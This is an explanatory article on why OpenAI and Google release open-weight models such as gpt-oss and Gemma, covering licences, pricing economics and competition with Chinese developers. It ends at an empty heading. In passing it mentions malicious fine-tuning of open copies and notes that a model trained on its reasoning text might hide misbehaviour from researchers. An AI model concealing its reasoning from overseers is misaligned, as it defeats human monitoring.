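# Defensive open-weight releases by leading AI firms: gpt-oss, Gemma and the contest over open models

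## Open-weight models and how lagging developers use them against leaders

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. The firms with the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and charge for access. Since 2025 the most capable open-weight models have mostly come from developers that trail those firms, many of them Chinese. OpenAI and Google earn their money from closed models but now publish open-weight ones as well (gpt-oss and Gemma). These are usually seen as defensive counter-releases, models that a leader gives away to win back users from rivals' free ones. Whether a counter-release can work depends on what the rivals gain by giving their models away.

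### Weights, access and licences

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, likens them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the system predicts text well. Anyone with the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model privately. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples, such as a hospital's discharge letters, so that it does one job better. The result is a derivative, a model made by adapting another model's published weights.

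Customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They type into the owner's app, or connect their software to the owner's paid interface (an API) and pay by the token, a unit of text of about three quarters of a word. Sellers quote prices per million tokens, usually lower for input than for output. A firm's flagship is the most capable model it sells at a given time. Leaders here are the firms whose flagships are at or near the best available, chiefly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A lagging developer is a company or state-backed laboratory whose best model trails those flagships.

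The owner of a closed model can raise its price, alter it, cut off a customer or block requests for help with a weapon. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this to the copies people already have. People can train the safeguards out of a copy or train dangerous skills into it, which is called malicious fine-tuning. Some developers test their own models this way before release. Rivals also benefit from open models through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Distillation also works on closed models, but their owners can at least try to detect it and shut the account.

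Executives and journalists often call these models "open source", but the models don't meet the strictest definition of the term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has published one for AI that requires the developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An open-weight release normally lacks the complete code and the data information, so a company that downloads such a model can adapt it but cannot rebuild it or check what it was trained on. "We might not know what's in there," the Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Krywko. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library for such models, found that the share going to models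 with disclosed training data had fallen from 79.3% to 39%.

Licences also differ in ways that matter commercially. *Apache License 2.0*, a standard software licence listed by SPDX, gives users a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable right to copy and adapt the work. Irrevocability is the most valuable of these terms for a business, because a firm that has built a product on such a model keeps its rights if the developer changes its mind. The MIT licence is similarly permissive. According to the newsletter Interconnected, Alibaba's Qwen series uses Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek's R1 uses MIT.

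Meta's own *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the release date to ask Meta for permission, which Meta may refuse. Few companies are that large, and most of those are Meta's competitors. Everyone else must display "Built with Llama" on products that contain the model, obey a use policy, and delete the model if Meta terminates the agreement for a breach. The 2023 terms barred users from using Llama 2 to improve other language models, as Fortune (2023) noted. By September 2024 Meta allowed this, as long as the new model's name began with "Llama". These conditions were probably no more than a nuisance for most users.

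### How a free model cuts into a leader's profits

Most people who use an open-weight model buy access from a host, a company that runs the model on its own accelerators (specialised AI chips) and charges by the token. Only the owner of a closed model, or a partner it approves, can sell access to it, whereas any host can sell access to an open model under a permissive licence without paying the developer a fee. If one host charges far more than its chips cost to rent, another can offer the same weights for less. The price therefore falls towards the cost of computing plus an ordinary profit. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, likewise describes the price as bounded by the cost of renting accelerators and not set by any single vendor.

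*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared the same open models across several hosts and found differences in price, speed, reliability and even the quality of the answers, partly because some hosts compress the weights to save memory. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but buyers could not infer quality from price. Prices are still generally low. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, used data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, and found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence.

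Part of that gap reflects differences in cost. Some open models are cheaper to run. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters (roughly, weights) but uses only 37 billion at each step. The leaders also have to recover training costs, which hosts do not. But some of the gap is likely to be rent, meaning profit above the normal return, which a seller earns because buyers have no close substitute.

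The spoiler strategy is to attack those rents by giving a strong model away. Take a developer whose best model is good but plainly not the best. Sold as a closed product, it would earn little, because buyers who care most about quality will pay a leader instead. Publishing it therefore costs the developer little in lost sales. Hosts pick the model up and compete its price down. Now everyone who buys from a leader has somewhere else to go, and the leader can charge only as much extra as its better quality is worth to the buyer:

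highest price for the closed model = price of the open model + value to the buyer of the difference in quality

Suppose, for illustration, that hosts sell the open model at $1 per million tokens, and the flagship's better work is worth another $4 to a certain buyer. The leader can charge that buyer up to $5. If the next open model closes half the quality gap, the maximum price falls to $3, even though the flagship hasn't changed. If an open model fully matches the flagship, the maximum falls to $1. The leader is in financial trouble well before that point, because its margin over running costs also has to pay for training.

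*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open models cap what closed providers can charge even if no users switch, because the threat of switching is credible. A procurement manager who can name a cheap alternative gets a discount. Market share is therefore a poor gauge of whether a spoiler has succeeded, and prices and margins are better ones.

A leader can respond by releasing a better model and charging more for it until open models catch up. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open model matching it. If the lag is short, the leader has few months to earn back the cost of training. The strategy therefore denies profits on models of a given quality, but a leader that keeps releasing better models loses only the profits on its older ones.

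Leading developers lose more than lagging ones by releasing open weights. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in a talk that a firm that is really leading has an "incredibly valuable asset" and no reason to hand it to competitors, while followers can use a release to show how advanced they are (Gordon, *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, Fortune). Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", as it would for firms that sell access to models (Fortune, 2025). Meta earns its money elsewhere, and Alibaba's executives argue that Qwen brings customers to the company's cloud service. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, still sells subscriptions and API access to a model that others may host. Lagging developers that use open releases against leaders need some such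 income, because the releases themselves bring in none.

Releasing weights lowers the price ceiling whatever the developer's motive, though none of this shows that developers do it to hurt rivals. Their other motives include recruiting, reputation, state policy, and access to hosts' chips when their own computing capacity is short.

A better objection is that buyers may not regard the open model as a substitute. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found almost no relation between a model's price and its use, with closed models handling high-value tasks while open ones handled high-volume, lower-value work. Taboga cites another study of the same marketplace, covering May to September 2025, in which closed models processed roughly 80% of tokens. They averaged $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance.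 He attributes the premium to reliability, integration with other tools and the difficulty of switching. These all count as quality in the equation above, and an open model doesn't gain any of them by matching a flagship on a benchmark. The spoiler therefore probably lowers the price ceiling by much less than benchmark scores suggest.

### From Llama to Kimi K2

Meta, an American company with a weaker model than OpenAI's, started this contest. It released the first LLaMA and the code to run it on 24 February 2023. PBS reports that the Open Source Initiative criticised the release terms for barring commercial reuse. Llama 2, released in July, allowed commercial reuse. For a few months, models from the French start-up Mistral were a more popular base for new models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, found that Mistral's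 models accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta regained the lead with Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, and its share of new derivatives peaked at 44% that August.

These models were useful, but they did not threaten anyone's flagship. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* rates the mid-sized Llama 3 as equal to or better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT in late 2022. By the time Llama 3 came out, OpenAI had been selling the much stronger GPT-4 for a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models lagged the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). At the long end of that range, a leader has nearly two years to earn money from a model before an open one matches it.

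DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, shortened the time open models took to catch up with closed ones. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o at about a twentieth of the price. In the same month the best Chinese open model passed the best American one on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In its announcement DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance on par with o1, which OpenAI had released in full only the month before, and told users to "distill & commercialize freely". The two models had broadly similar benchmark scores at release in mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while VentureBeat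 lists o1 at $15 and $60.

DeepSeek also reported spending only about $5.6 million to train the base model, excluding earlier research and experiments, and about $294,000 on the later stage that turned it into R1. Most of the evidence for this efficiency came from DeepSeek itself, and later analysts doubted it. Investors still took it seriously. Between 24 and 27 January, shares of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17%, and Taboga reads the episode chiefly as a scare about demand for chips. Shares of firms that sell or distribute AI models moved less, with Alphabet down 4.2%, Microsoft down 2.1% and Meta up 1.9%. These figures are weak evidence of how investors expected the leaders' rents to change, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares and the period fell in an earnings season.

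Alibaba's Qwen models rose with less drama and ended up more widely used. Where DeepSeek put out a few very large models, Alibaba published dozens, many small enough for a single graphics card. Its share of new derivatives was 1% in January 2024. After Qwen 2.5 that September it climbed quickly, and from May 2025, just after Qwen3, it stayed at 40% or more. DeepSeek meanwhile dominated hosted use, with up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's data in June 2025. Meta's share of those tokens had been 37.4% in January. By August, after a poorly received Llama 4, it was zero. (OpenRouter supplied only each month's ten most-used open models, so "zero" means that no Llama model made the list.)

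In March 2025 American open models still led in total downloads, with 177 million against 97 million for Chinese models and 65 million for European ones, by Lambert and Brand's count. Chinese models passed American ones in late July, and in September Qwen alone overtook Llama, at 325.4 million to 323.7 million. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was one of several strong Chinese releases that summer. It drew far fewer downloads than Qwen and mattered more for showing that another Chinese company could produce a very large, capable open model. Its successor, K3, came close to the leaders' flagships in July 2026. Meta switched to a closed flagship in April 2026, but Fortune (2026) reported that by August it was promising open weights again.

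Lambert and Brand run a project that campaigns for American open models, so they have an interest in presenting China's rise as alarming. But *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which covers all kinds of models on Hugging Face, also finds that China has overtaken the United States, with 17.1% of the past year's downloads against 15.8%. The bigger problem is that downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from its own machines counts once. About three quarters of the tracked downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are much smaller than flagship models.

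### What the two sides are competing for

Developers of open models compete most visibly for users and derivatives, the new models that others build on top of theirs. Derivatives matter because developers form habits around a base model. City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) describes the Chinese labs' bet that if thousands of developers build on a model, its architecture and tools become the foundation for what others make next. Downloads, hosted tokens and counts of derivatives measure success in this competition, with the faults just described.

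A developer's rents can rise or fall without any change in its number of users. A leader that releases a small model for laptops may get tens of millions of downloads but protect no profits if nobody was paying much for models of that quality. A spoiler can also force a leader to cut prices even if the leader keeps every customer.

The third prize is influence over standards and values. It is partly technical, such as which tools and formats developers learn first, and partly political, since a model's developer decides how it answers on contested subjects and what it declines to discuss. Taboga lists censorship in Chinese models among the ways models of equal ability differ. Toner says organisations that make their technology freely available can gain "soft power". Shortly before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted the world to build on "an open AI stack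 created in the United States, based on democratic values". Influence is the hardest of the three prizes to measure. Download counts show how widely a model has spread, but anyone who fine-tunes the weights can also change how the model answers, so it is unclear how much of the original developer's influence reaches people who use a derivative.

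## What OpenAI and Google released, and what they kept closed

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, but did not publish those of another language model until gpt-oss, almost six years later. In between, it released some specialised systems, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. Google began publishing its Gemma models in February 2024, almost a year before DeepSeek released R1. The idea of a defensive counter-release fits gpt-oss much better than Gemma.

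### OpenAI's change of mind

Sam Altman signalled the change in a Reddit question session on 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1. A user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. Altman answered that the company was discussing it, and that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here". An agency story in Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), presented this as a response to DeepSeek. The rest of his reply, which appears in eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*, was more cautious. He wrote that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view, and that it was "not our current highest priority".

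Two months later, at the end of March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months. Industry insiders who spoke to Fortune gave reasons beyond DeepSeek. They said that businesses wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and that OpenAI's shrinking lead made it harder to justify keeping everything closed.

Altman first aimed to release the model in early summer, then asked for more time in June. By 12 July, with the launch due the following week, he had postponed it again without giving a new date. He said the team needed to run more safety tests, especially on "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who helped lead the research, called the model "phenomenal" but added, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw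 it from service as it routinely does with its closed models. The delay lasted about three weeks. OpenAI concluded from its tests, which included malicious fine-tuning, that the model was safe enough to release.

### The two gpt-oss models

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose names give rounded parameter counts. The accompanying *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters, respectively.

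Both gpt-oss models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the weights sit in parallel blocks called experts and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The larger model has 128 experts in each of its 36 layers and uses four per layer, so only 5.1 billion parameters are active for a given token. The smaller one has 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, also uses four per layer, and has 3.6 billion active parameters. This makes the models fast and reduces the computation they need, but the whole model must still sit in memory because the router might pick any expert.

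OpenAI compressed the weights to reduce the memory the models need. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, and at that precision gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 GB, far too much for one chip. OpenAI stored more than 90% of the parameters in 4.25 bits each, which cut the file to about 65 GB. It also did the later stages of training with the weights already compressed, which should limit any loss of quality. The larger model can therefore run on a single accelerator with 80 GB of memory, a data-centre chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the smaller one can run on a machine with 16 GB, such as a good laptop.

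An independent evaluation, *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), measured about the same memory use. On matched hardware it recorded 128 tokens a second for the larger model and 178 for the smaller, which also used 2.6 times less energy per answer. (It puts the number of active experts in the larger model at eight, which contradicts OpenAI's own figure, so its technical details need some caution.)

OpenAI released gpt-oss under the irrevocable Apache 2.0 licence, with a separate usage policy. Ruiz and Patel, in *OpenAI’s open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*, told IBM's customers that the models come without content filters or moderation systems and that users would have to add their own. The models refuse many harmful requests by default, but they lack the extra monitoring that OpenAI runs around ChatGPT.

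Both are reasoning models, and developers can set the effort to low, medium or high with one sentence of instructions. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school pupils, the larger model solved 50.4% of problems at low effort and 92.5% at high effort, without outside tools. High effort takes more time and money because the model writes far more tokens for each problem.

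Anyone who runs the gpt-oss models can read their full reasoning. OpenAI shows users of its closed reasoning models only summaries, and in 2024 it gave competitive advantage as one reason. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI says it put no direct training pressure on the reasoning text of either gpt-oss model, since a model trained to write acceptable-looking reasoning may hide misbehaviour that researchers would want to catch. The text can therefore be untidy. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model was told never to mention the number five, but it used the word freely in its reasoning and avoided it only in its answer. OpenAI advises developers not to show the reasoning to their users.

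### How close the models came to OpenAI's paid ones

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three of its closed reasoning models: o3-mini, released in January 2025, and o3 and o4-mini, both released that April. o3 was its strongest at the time, and o4-mini was a cheaper model. OpenAI claimed "near-parity" with o4-mini for the larger open model and results similar to o3-mini for the smaller one.

OpenAI described gpt-oss-120b differently in the two documents it published that day. According to the announcement, the model "matches or exceeds" o4-mini on programming contests, general knowledge and the use of software tools, and beats it on competition mathematics and health questions. According to the model card, it "approaches" or "comes close to" o4-mini on most of the same abilities. The model card is probably the better guide, because its wording is closer to what a researcher would defend, but the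 difference is small.

OpenAI trained the models on mostly English text and tested them on a general knowledge exam that professionals had translated into 14 languages. The larger model averaged 81.3%, just above o3-mini at 80.7% but below o4-mini at 85.2% and o3 at 88.8%. It was about two points behind o4-mini in Spanish and more than eight behind in Yoruba, where it scored 62.4%. The larger gap in Yoruba fits poorly with one of OpenAI's stated aims for the release, which was to help emerging markets.

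The smaller model did surprisingly well on reasoning problems. At high reasoning effort it solved 60.7% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, while a model almost six times its size solved 62.4%. With access to a programming tool, it scored slightly higher than the larger model on the AIME 2025 math contest, 98.7% to 97.9%, though scores this high barely distinguish the two. It did much worse on questions that depend on stored knowledge, since a model with fewer parameters has less room for facts. It scored 71.5% to the larger model's 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 42.5% to 57.6% on HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations.

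OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with other developers' open models in its tests of biological risk, but it published no comparison with Chinese models on the ordinary performance benchmarks. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) found the omission notable because Chinese models had recently beaten American ones on important reasoning tests. OpenAI told reporters it would leave such tests to others, who could "make up their own minds". Within days, the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed gpt-oss-120b a little behind DeepSeek's updated R1 and further behind Alibaba's newest large Qwen3, though both of those are much bigger and harder to run. David Brown, an Amazon executive, told Axios in *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* that he expected the new models to offer five times as much performance for the price as DeepSeek's. His figure was a forecast,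 and Amazon sells access to gpt-oss. OpenAI may have published the best open model for its size while Chinese developers still had the best one overall.

### What stayed private

Goldman writes that the release kept OpenAI's most valuable intellectual property secret. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, had argued before the launch that OpenAI was using only publicly known components in the architecture so that rivals would learn nothing about how its best models work. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, thought this was the best a company could do to be useful to the public without endangering its business.

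The model card contradicts Goldman's example of a secret, however. She reports that OpenAI did not describe the router and that 12 of 64 experts are active, but the card describes a standard router and gives 4 of 128. OpenAI also could not have hidden the router, because it is part of the weights that anyone can download. An open-weight release reveals the whole architecture of the released model.

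OpenAI kept most details of how it trained the gpt-oss models private. It described the training text only briefly, as trillions of tokens focused on science, coding and general knowledge, with hazardous material filtered out, especially on biological weapons. The text stops at June 2024, 14 months before the models' release. OpenAI declined to tell Axios what the models had learned from or how their training differed from that of its closed models, though it did say that the later stages used techniques similar to those behind o3. The weights therefore carry some of the benefit of OpenAI's private methods, but a competitor can't easily work out those methods from the weights. OpenAI also released only the finished models, not the base versions from before this later training, which many researchers would have preferred as a starting point.

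OpenAI did disclose that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips, and that the smaller model needed a little over a tenth as much. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour when it estimated a cost of $5.6 million for its V3 base model. At that rate, the larger gpt-oss run would have cost about $4.2 million. Altman called the models "the result of billions of dollars of research". Both figures can be true, since the billions covered earlier research that mostly served other products.

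OpenAI also kept some abilities for paying customers. gpt-oss handled only text, while most of OpenAI's other recent models could also work with images or sound. In its announcement, the company said its paid models "remain the best option" for developers who wanted these abilities, built-in tools or easy integration with its platform. At launch, OpenAI did not sell access to gpt-oss through its own API, leaving that to outside hosting companies. Axios noted that cloud companies other than Microsoft could offer an OpenAI model for the first time.

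### GPT-5 and the missing successor

OpenAI released GPT-5, its new flagship, on 7 August, two days after gpt-oss. On competition mathematics there was little between them: OpenAI reported 94.6% for GPT-5 on AIME 2025 without tools, against 92.5% for gpt-oss-120b. The gap was much larger in work that people pay for. GPT-5 solved 74.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, 12 points more than the open model. On the hardest HealthBench conversations gpt-oss-120b scored 30.0%, nearly the same as o3, which was the best OpenAI had to sell on the day the weights came out. GPT-5 scored 46.2%. (OpenAI may have run the tests slightly differently for the two models, so small differences mean little.)

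For the two days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI was giving away a model close to the second tier of its own range. It must have known that GPT-5 was almost ready, and the timing suggests that it chose a level of quality its next product would surpass. Nobody at OpenAI has said so, however, and the July delay shows that the exact date was partly an accident. If the model had come out in June as first planned, the gap to the flagship would have looked smaller for longer.

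OpenAI extended the family once, in October 2025, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss in the same two sizes and under the same licence. A company that runs a forum or an online shop writes down its rules, and the model classifies each piece of text against them and explains its decision. According to The Decoder, operators can change their rules without retraining the model, whereas a conventional classifier has to learn new rules from fresh examples. According to TechInformed, OpenAI found the models more accurate than GPT-5's reasoning version on an internal test that applied several policies at once. OpenAI also conceded that a classifier trained on many labelled examples can still do better on complex risks, and that the models may be too slow and costly to check all content continuously.

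OpenAI doesn't seem to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss by November 2026. When Axios asked in August 2025, OpenAI wouldn't commit to a schedule for future open models. A year later it was still directing people who wanted open weights to gpt-oss, and it listed gpt-oss-safeguard as a research preview. The releases listed on OpenAI's product announcements page from 9 July to 4 November 2026 include no open-weight models.

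Closed models kept improving in the meantime. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. It also reports that OpenAI rated Astra and its cheaper companion Sol "critical" for cybersecurity risk, which would make it very hard to release the weights of a model that strong. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it had already been selling a model of similar ability for about four months. By November 2026 that had grown to 19 months, and gpt-oss was still the best general-purpose model it had given away.

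### OpenAI's reasons, official and otherwise

On launch day OpenAI gave the usual corporate reasons for the release, saying that open models lower costs for small organisations and poorer countries, and suit hospitals, governments and others whose data can't leave their premises. AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake had tried the models before release. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the models "complementary" to its other products.

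A second OpenAI statement, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), was aimed at governments. It describes a world that builds AI on "US-led rails" and refers to "swing states" that might otherwise choose "autocratic AI". It argues that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards others follow, and that shared tools improve as more people work on them, as happened with Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. It also notes that the White House had just endorsed open-weight models in its AI Action Plan. These passages do not name DeepSeek or Qwen.

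Altman did cite Chinese competition a few days later. He told reporters at a dinner that without the release "the world was gonna be mostly built on Chinese open-source models", Fortune reported. He said this wasn't the only factor in the decision, but it "loomed large". Windows Central attributes the same words to a CNBC interview. *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China* (Buntz, 2025) dates the dinner to 14 August and the published remarks to 18 and 19 August, so both reports probably describe the same conversation.

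Altman had something to gain from this explanation, because officials in Washington worry about China and a company that wants their help benefits from presenting its product as patriotic. But the order of events supports him. He conceded the point on open weights less than two weeks after R1 appeared, though he said it wasn't a priority at the time, and OpenAI had a plan by the end of March. The other pressures that Fortune's insiders described, such as customers who wanted to run models themselves, had existed for years without prompting OpenAI to act. gpt-oss is therefore defensive in the fairly strong sense that OpenAI would probably not have released it in 2025 without strong open rivals.

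### Gemma from 2024 to 2026

Google's open models have a longer history. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page describes them as lightweight models built from the same technology as Gemini, the company's closed family. The first Gemma came out on 21 February 2024 in versions with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Gemma 7B scored about 64% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. That was well below the scores Google had reported for its closed models, which were about 72% for the mid-range Gemini 1.0 Pro and 84% for the flagship Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google claimed only that Gemma beat other open models of similar size and some larger ones.

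Gemma 2 followed in June 2024 in versions with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, and a 2-billion version came a month later. The 27-billion model roughly matched Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was then six months old. Gemma 3 arrived on 12 March 2025, seven weeks after R1, in four sizes from 1 billion to 27 billion. All but the smallest accepted images as well as text. Google called it the most capable model that could run on a single chip, and said it had beaten DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's o3-mini in early Arena voting. Google's list did not include R1, which ranked above Gemma 3.

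Thirteen days after Gemma 3, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was far stronger at mathematics and programming. Like OpenAI with gpt-oss and GPT-5, Google released a good free model and then, almost at once, a much better closed one.

Until 2026 Google published all these models under its own Gemma terms. These allowed commercial use but prohibited a list of uses, and users had to pass the same restrictions on to anyone who received a derivative. Models distilled from Gemma's outputs counted as derivatives too. Google could also restrict any use that it believed broke the terms. Few people ran into trouble over the terms, but a custom licence that lets the developer cut off use gives a company's lawyers a reason to choose something else, such as one of Alibaba's Apache-licensed Qwen models.

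Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 under Apache 2.0, dropping its own licence terms. The family launched in four sizes. The two smallest, E2B and E4B, are for phones and other small devices. The third is a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for each token, and the largest has 31 billion, all active. Google said the largest model ranked third among open models on Arena's text leaderboard and the mixture-of-experts model sixth, ahead of rivals twenty times their size.

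That was an impressive result for models that fit on one chip. But Arena voters mostly judge single answers to short questions, so a model can please them without being able to finish long tasks. Google's own scores support this. In July 2026 it updated the Gemma 4 models and published new results for the 31-billion-parameter version, reproduced in The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*. The model handled 84% of simulated customer service requests for an airline and 62.7% for a telecoms company. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests longer tasks at a computer's command line, it scored 25.8%, up 4.5 points. Google had reported about 68% in February for Gemini 3.1 Pro, its flagship when Gemma 4 came out.

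At launch, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma scored about 84% on GPQA Diamond, almost exactly what Google had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 94%. On short-answer questions, Google was thus giving away a model that could run on a single accelerator and was about as good as its best model of twelve months before. On long tasks, Gemma was more than a year behind.

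Google added a fifth size on 3 June 2026. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents it as a multimodal model for laptops, meaning it accepts more than one kind of input. It is also "encoder-free". Most multimodal models use a separate network, an encoder, to turn pictures or recordings into something the language model can process, but this one leaves that work to the main model. ケータイ Watch's *グーグル「Gemma 4 12B」発表、メモリー16GBで動作するAIモデル* (2026) reports that it runs in 16 GB of memory and is the first mid-sized Gemma to take audio directly. Twelve billion parameters at 16 bits each would need 24 GB, so the laptop version must use compressed weights, as gpt-oss does.

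The July update is the latest known change to the Gemma family, and there is no sign of a Gemma 5 as of November 2026. The update fixed errors in how the models call other software, reduced the number of answers that stopped too early, and made the models read prompts 25 to 70% faster on one generation of Nvidia chips. Google kept the name Gemma 4, though some developers objected that it should have been Gemma 4.1. The name matters in practice because the update doesn't reach copies that people already have, so two companies that both say they use Gemma 4 31B may now be running different models.

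Google has never published a Gemma model with more than 31 billion parameters, though it has the means to train a larger one. The leading Chinese open models have several hundred billion. The size limit does much to keep Gemma from competing with Gemini, and OpenAI's choice of a model that fits on a single 80 GB chip had a similar effect for its own closed models. Many users also want models this small.

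### Whether Gemma is defensive

Google released the first Gemma eleven months before DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek can't be the reason Google started the Gemma series. Few people outside China were paying attention to Chinese open models at the time. Google also had a habit of publishing research models, and had released the weights of BERT, an influential language model, in 2018 and of T5 a year later.

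Google had open rivals before DeepSeek, chiefly Meta and Mistral. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued that open models were catching up quickly, that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection against them, and that Google should lead the open community instead of competing with it. The memo was one employee's opinion, not company policy, but it shows that someone at Google was making the defensive case nine months before Gemma appeared.

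Gemma would also be useful to Google without any rival. Android phones need models that run on the device, and Google already puts one, Gemini Nano, on some of them. Gemma 3n, which Google released for phones in mid-2025, shares its architecture with a newer version of Nano, so outside developers can build and test on a model close to the one phones will run. Google also rents out computing power. When it launched the first Gemma, it offered $300 in credits to new cloud customers and up to $500,000 in credits to researchers who applied. Developers who start with a free model on Google's machines may stay as customers, and academics get a model whose internals they can study, which Gemini doesn't allow.

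The strongest evidence that Google acted defensively is its change to Gemma's licence. Google's cloud and phone businesses had no obvious need to drop the old terms, which were no burden to most users. The terms mattered when a company was choosing between Gemma and a Qwen model with fewer conditions, and by 2026 Gemma trailed Qwen on most counts of downloads and derivatives. Most likely, Google started Gemma for several reasons, including Meta's success, and competition from China later led it to loosen the terms. Unlike gpt-oss, Gemma would probably exist in some form even if every rival had stayed closed.

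### The distance from each firm's flagship

The table shows how many months before each release the same firm had first sold a closed model with similar scores. It does not measure how much better the firm's current flagship was. The figures are estimates from published scores, mostly on questions with short answers, and they understate how far the open models lag on longer work. Gemma 3 has a range because it beat the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on Arena but only came near the May 2024 version on a harder edition of MMLU. Choosing the strongest rival also took judgement, since votes and test scores often ranked models differently.

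| Release | Date | Parameters | Licence | Nearest closed model from the same firm | Months behind | Strongest rival open model that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 21 February 2024 | 2 and 7 billion | Gemma terms | None; weaker than Gemini 1.0 Pro | No good match | Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) or Qwen1.5-72B (Alibaba) |
| Gemma 2 | 27 June 2024 | 9 and 27 billion | Gemma terms | Gemini 1.0 Pro (December 2023) | About 6 | Llama 3 70B (Meta) |
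| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | 1 to 27 billion | Gemma terms | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May to September 2024) | 6 to 10 | DeepSeek R1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 | o4-mini (April 2025) | About 4 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | 21 billion | Apache 2.0 | o3-mini (January 2025) | About 6 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | 21 and 117 billion | Apache 2.0 | Not comparable; classifies text | Not applicable | Not applicable |
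| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | E2B to 31 billion | Apache 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | About 12 | GLM-5 (Zhipu) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3 June 2026 | 12 billion | Apache 2.0 | Unclear; presumably below Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably more than 14 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) or DeepSeek V4 Pro |

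## Why a leading firm might give a model away

A firm that sells the best model usually loses money by giving away a good one, because some of its customers would settle for the free model or demand a lower price for the better one. Economists have described several situations in which a firm should do it anyway, most of which depend on what rivals have already given away and what else the firm sells.

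### A worked example

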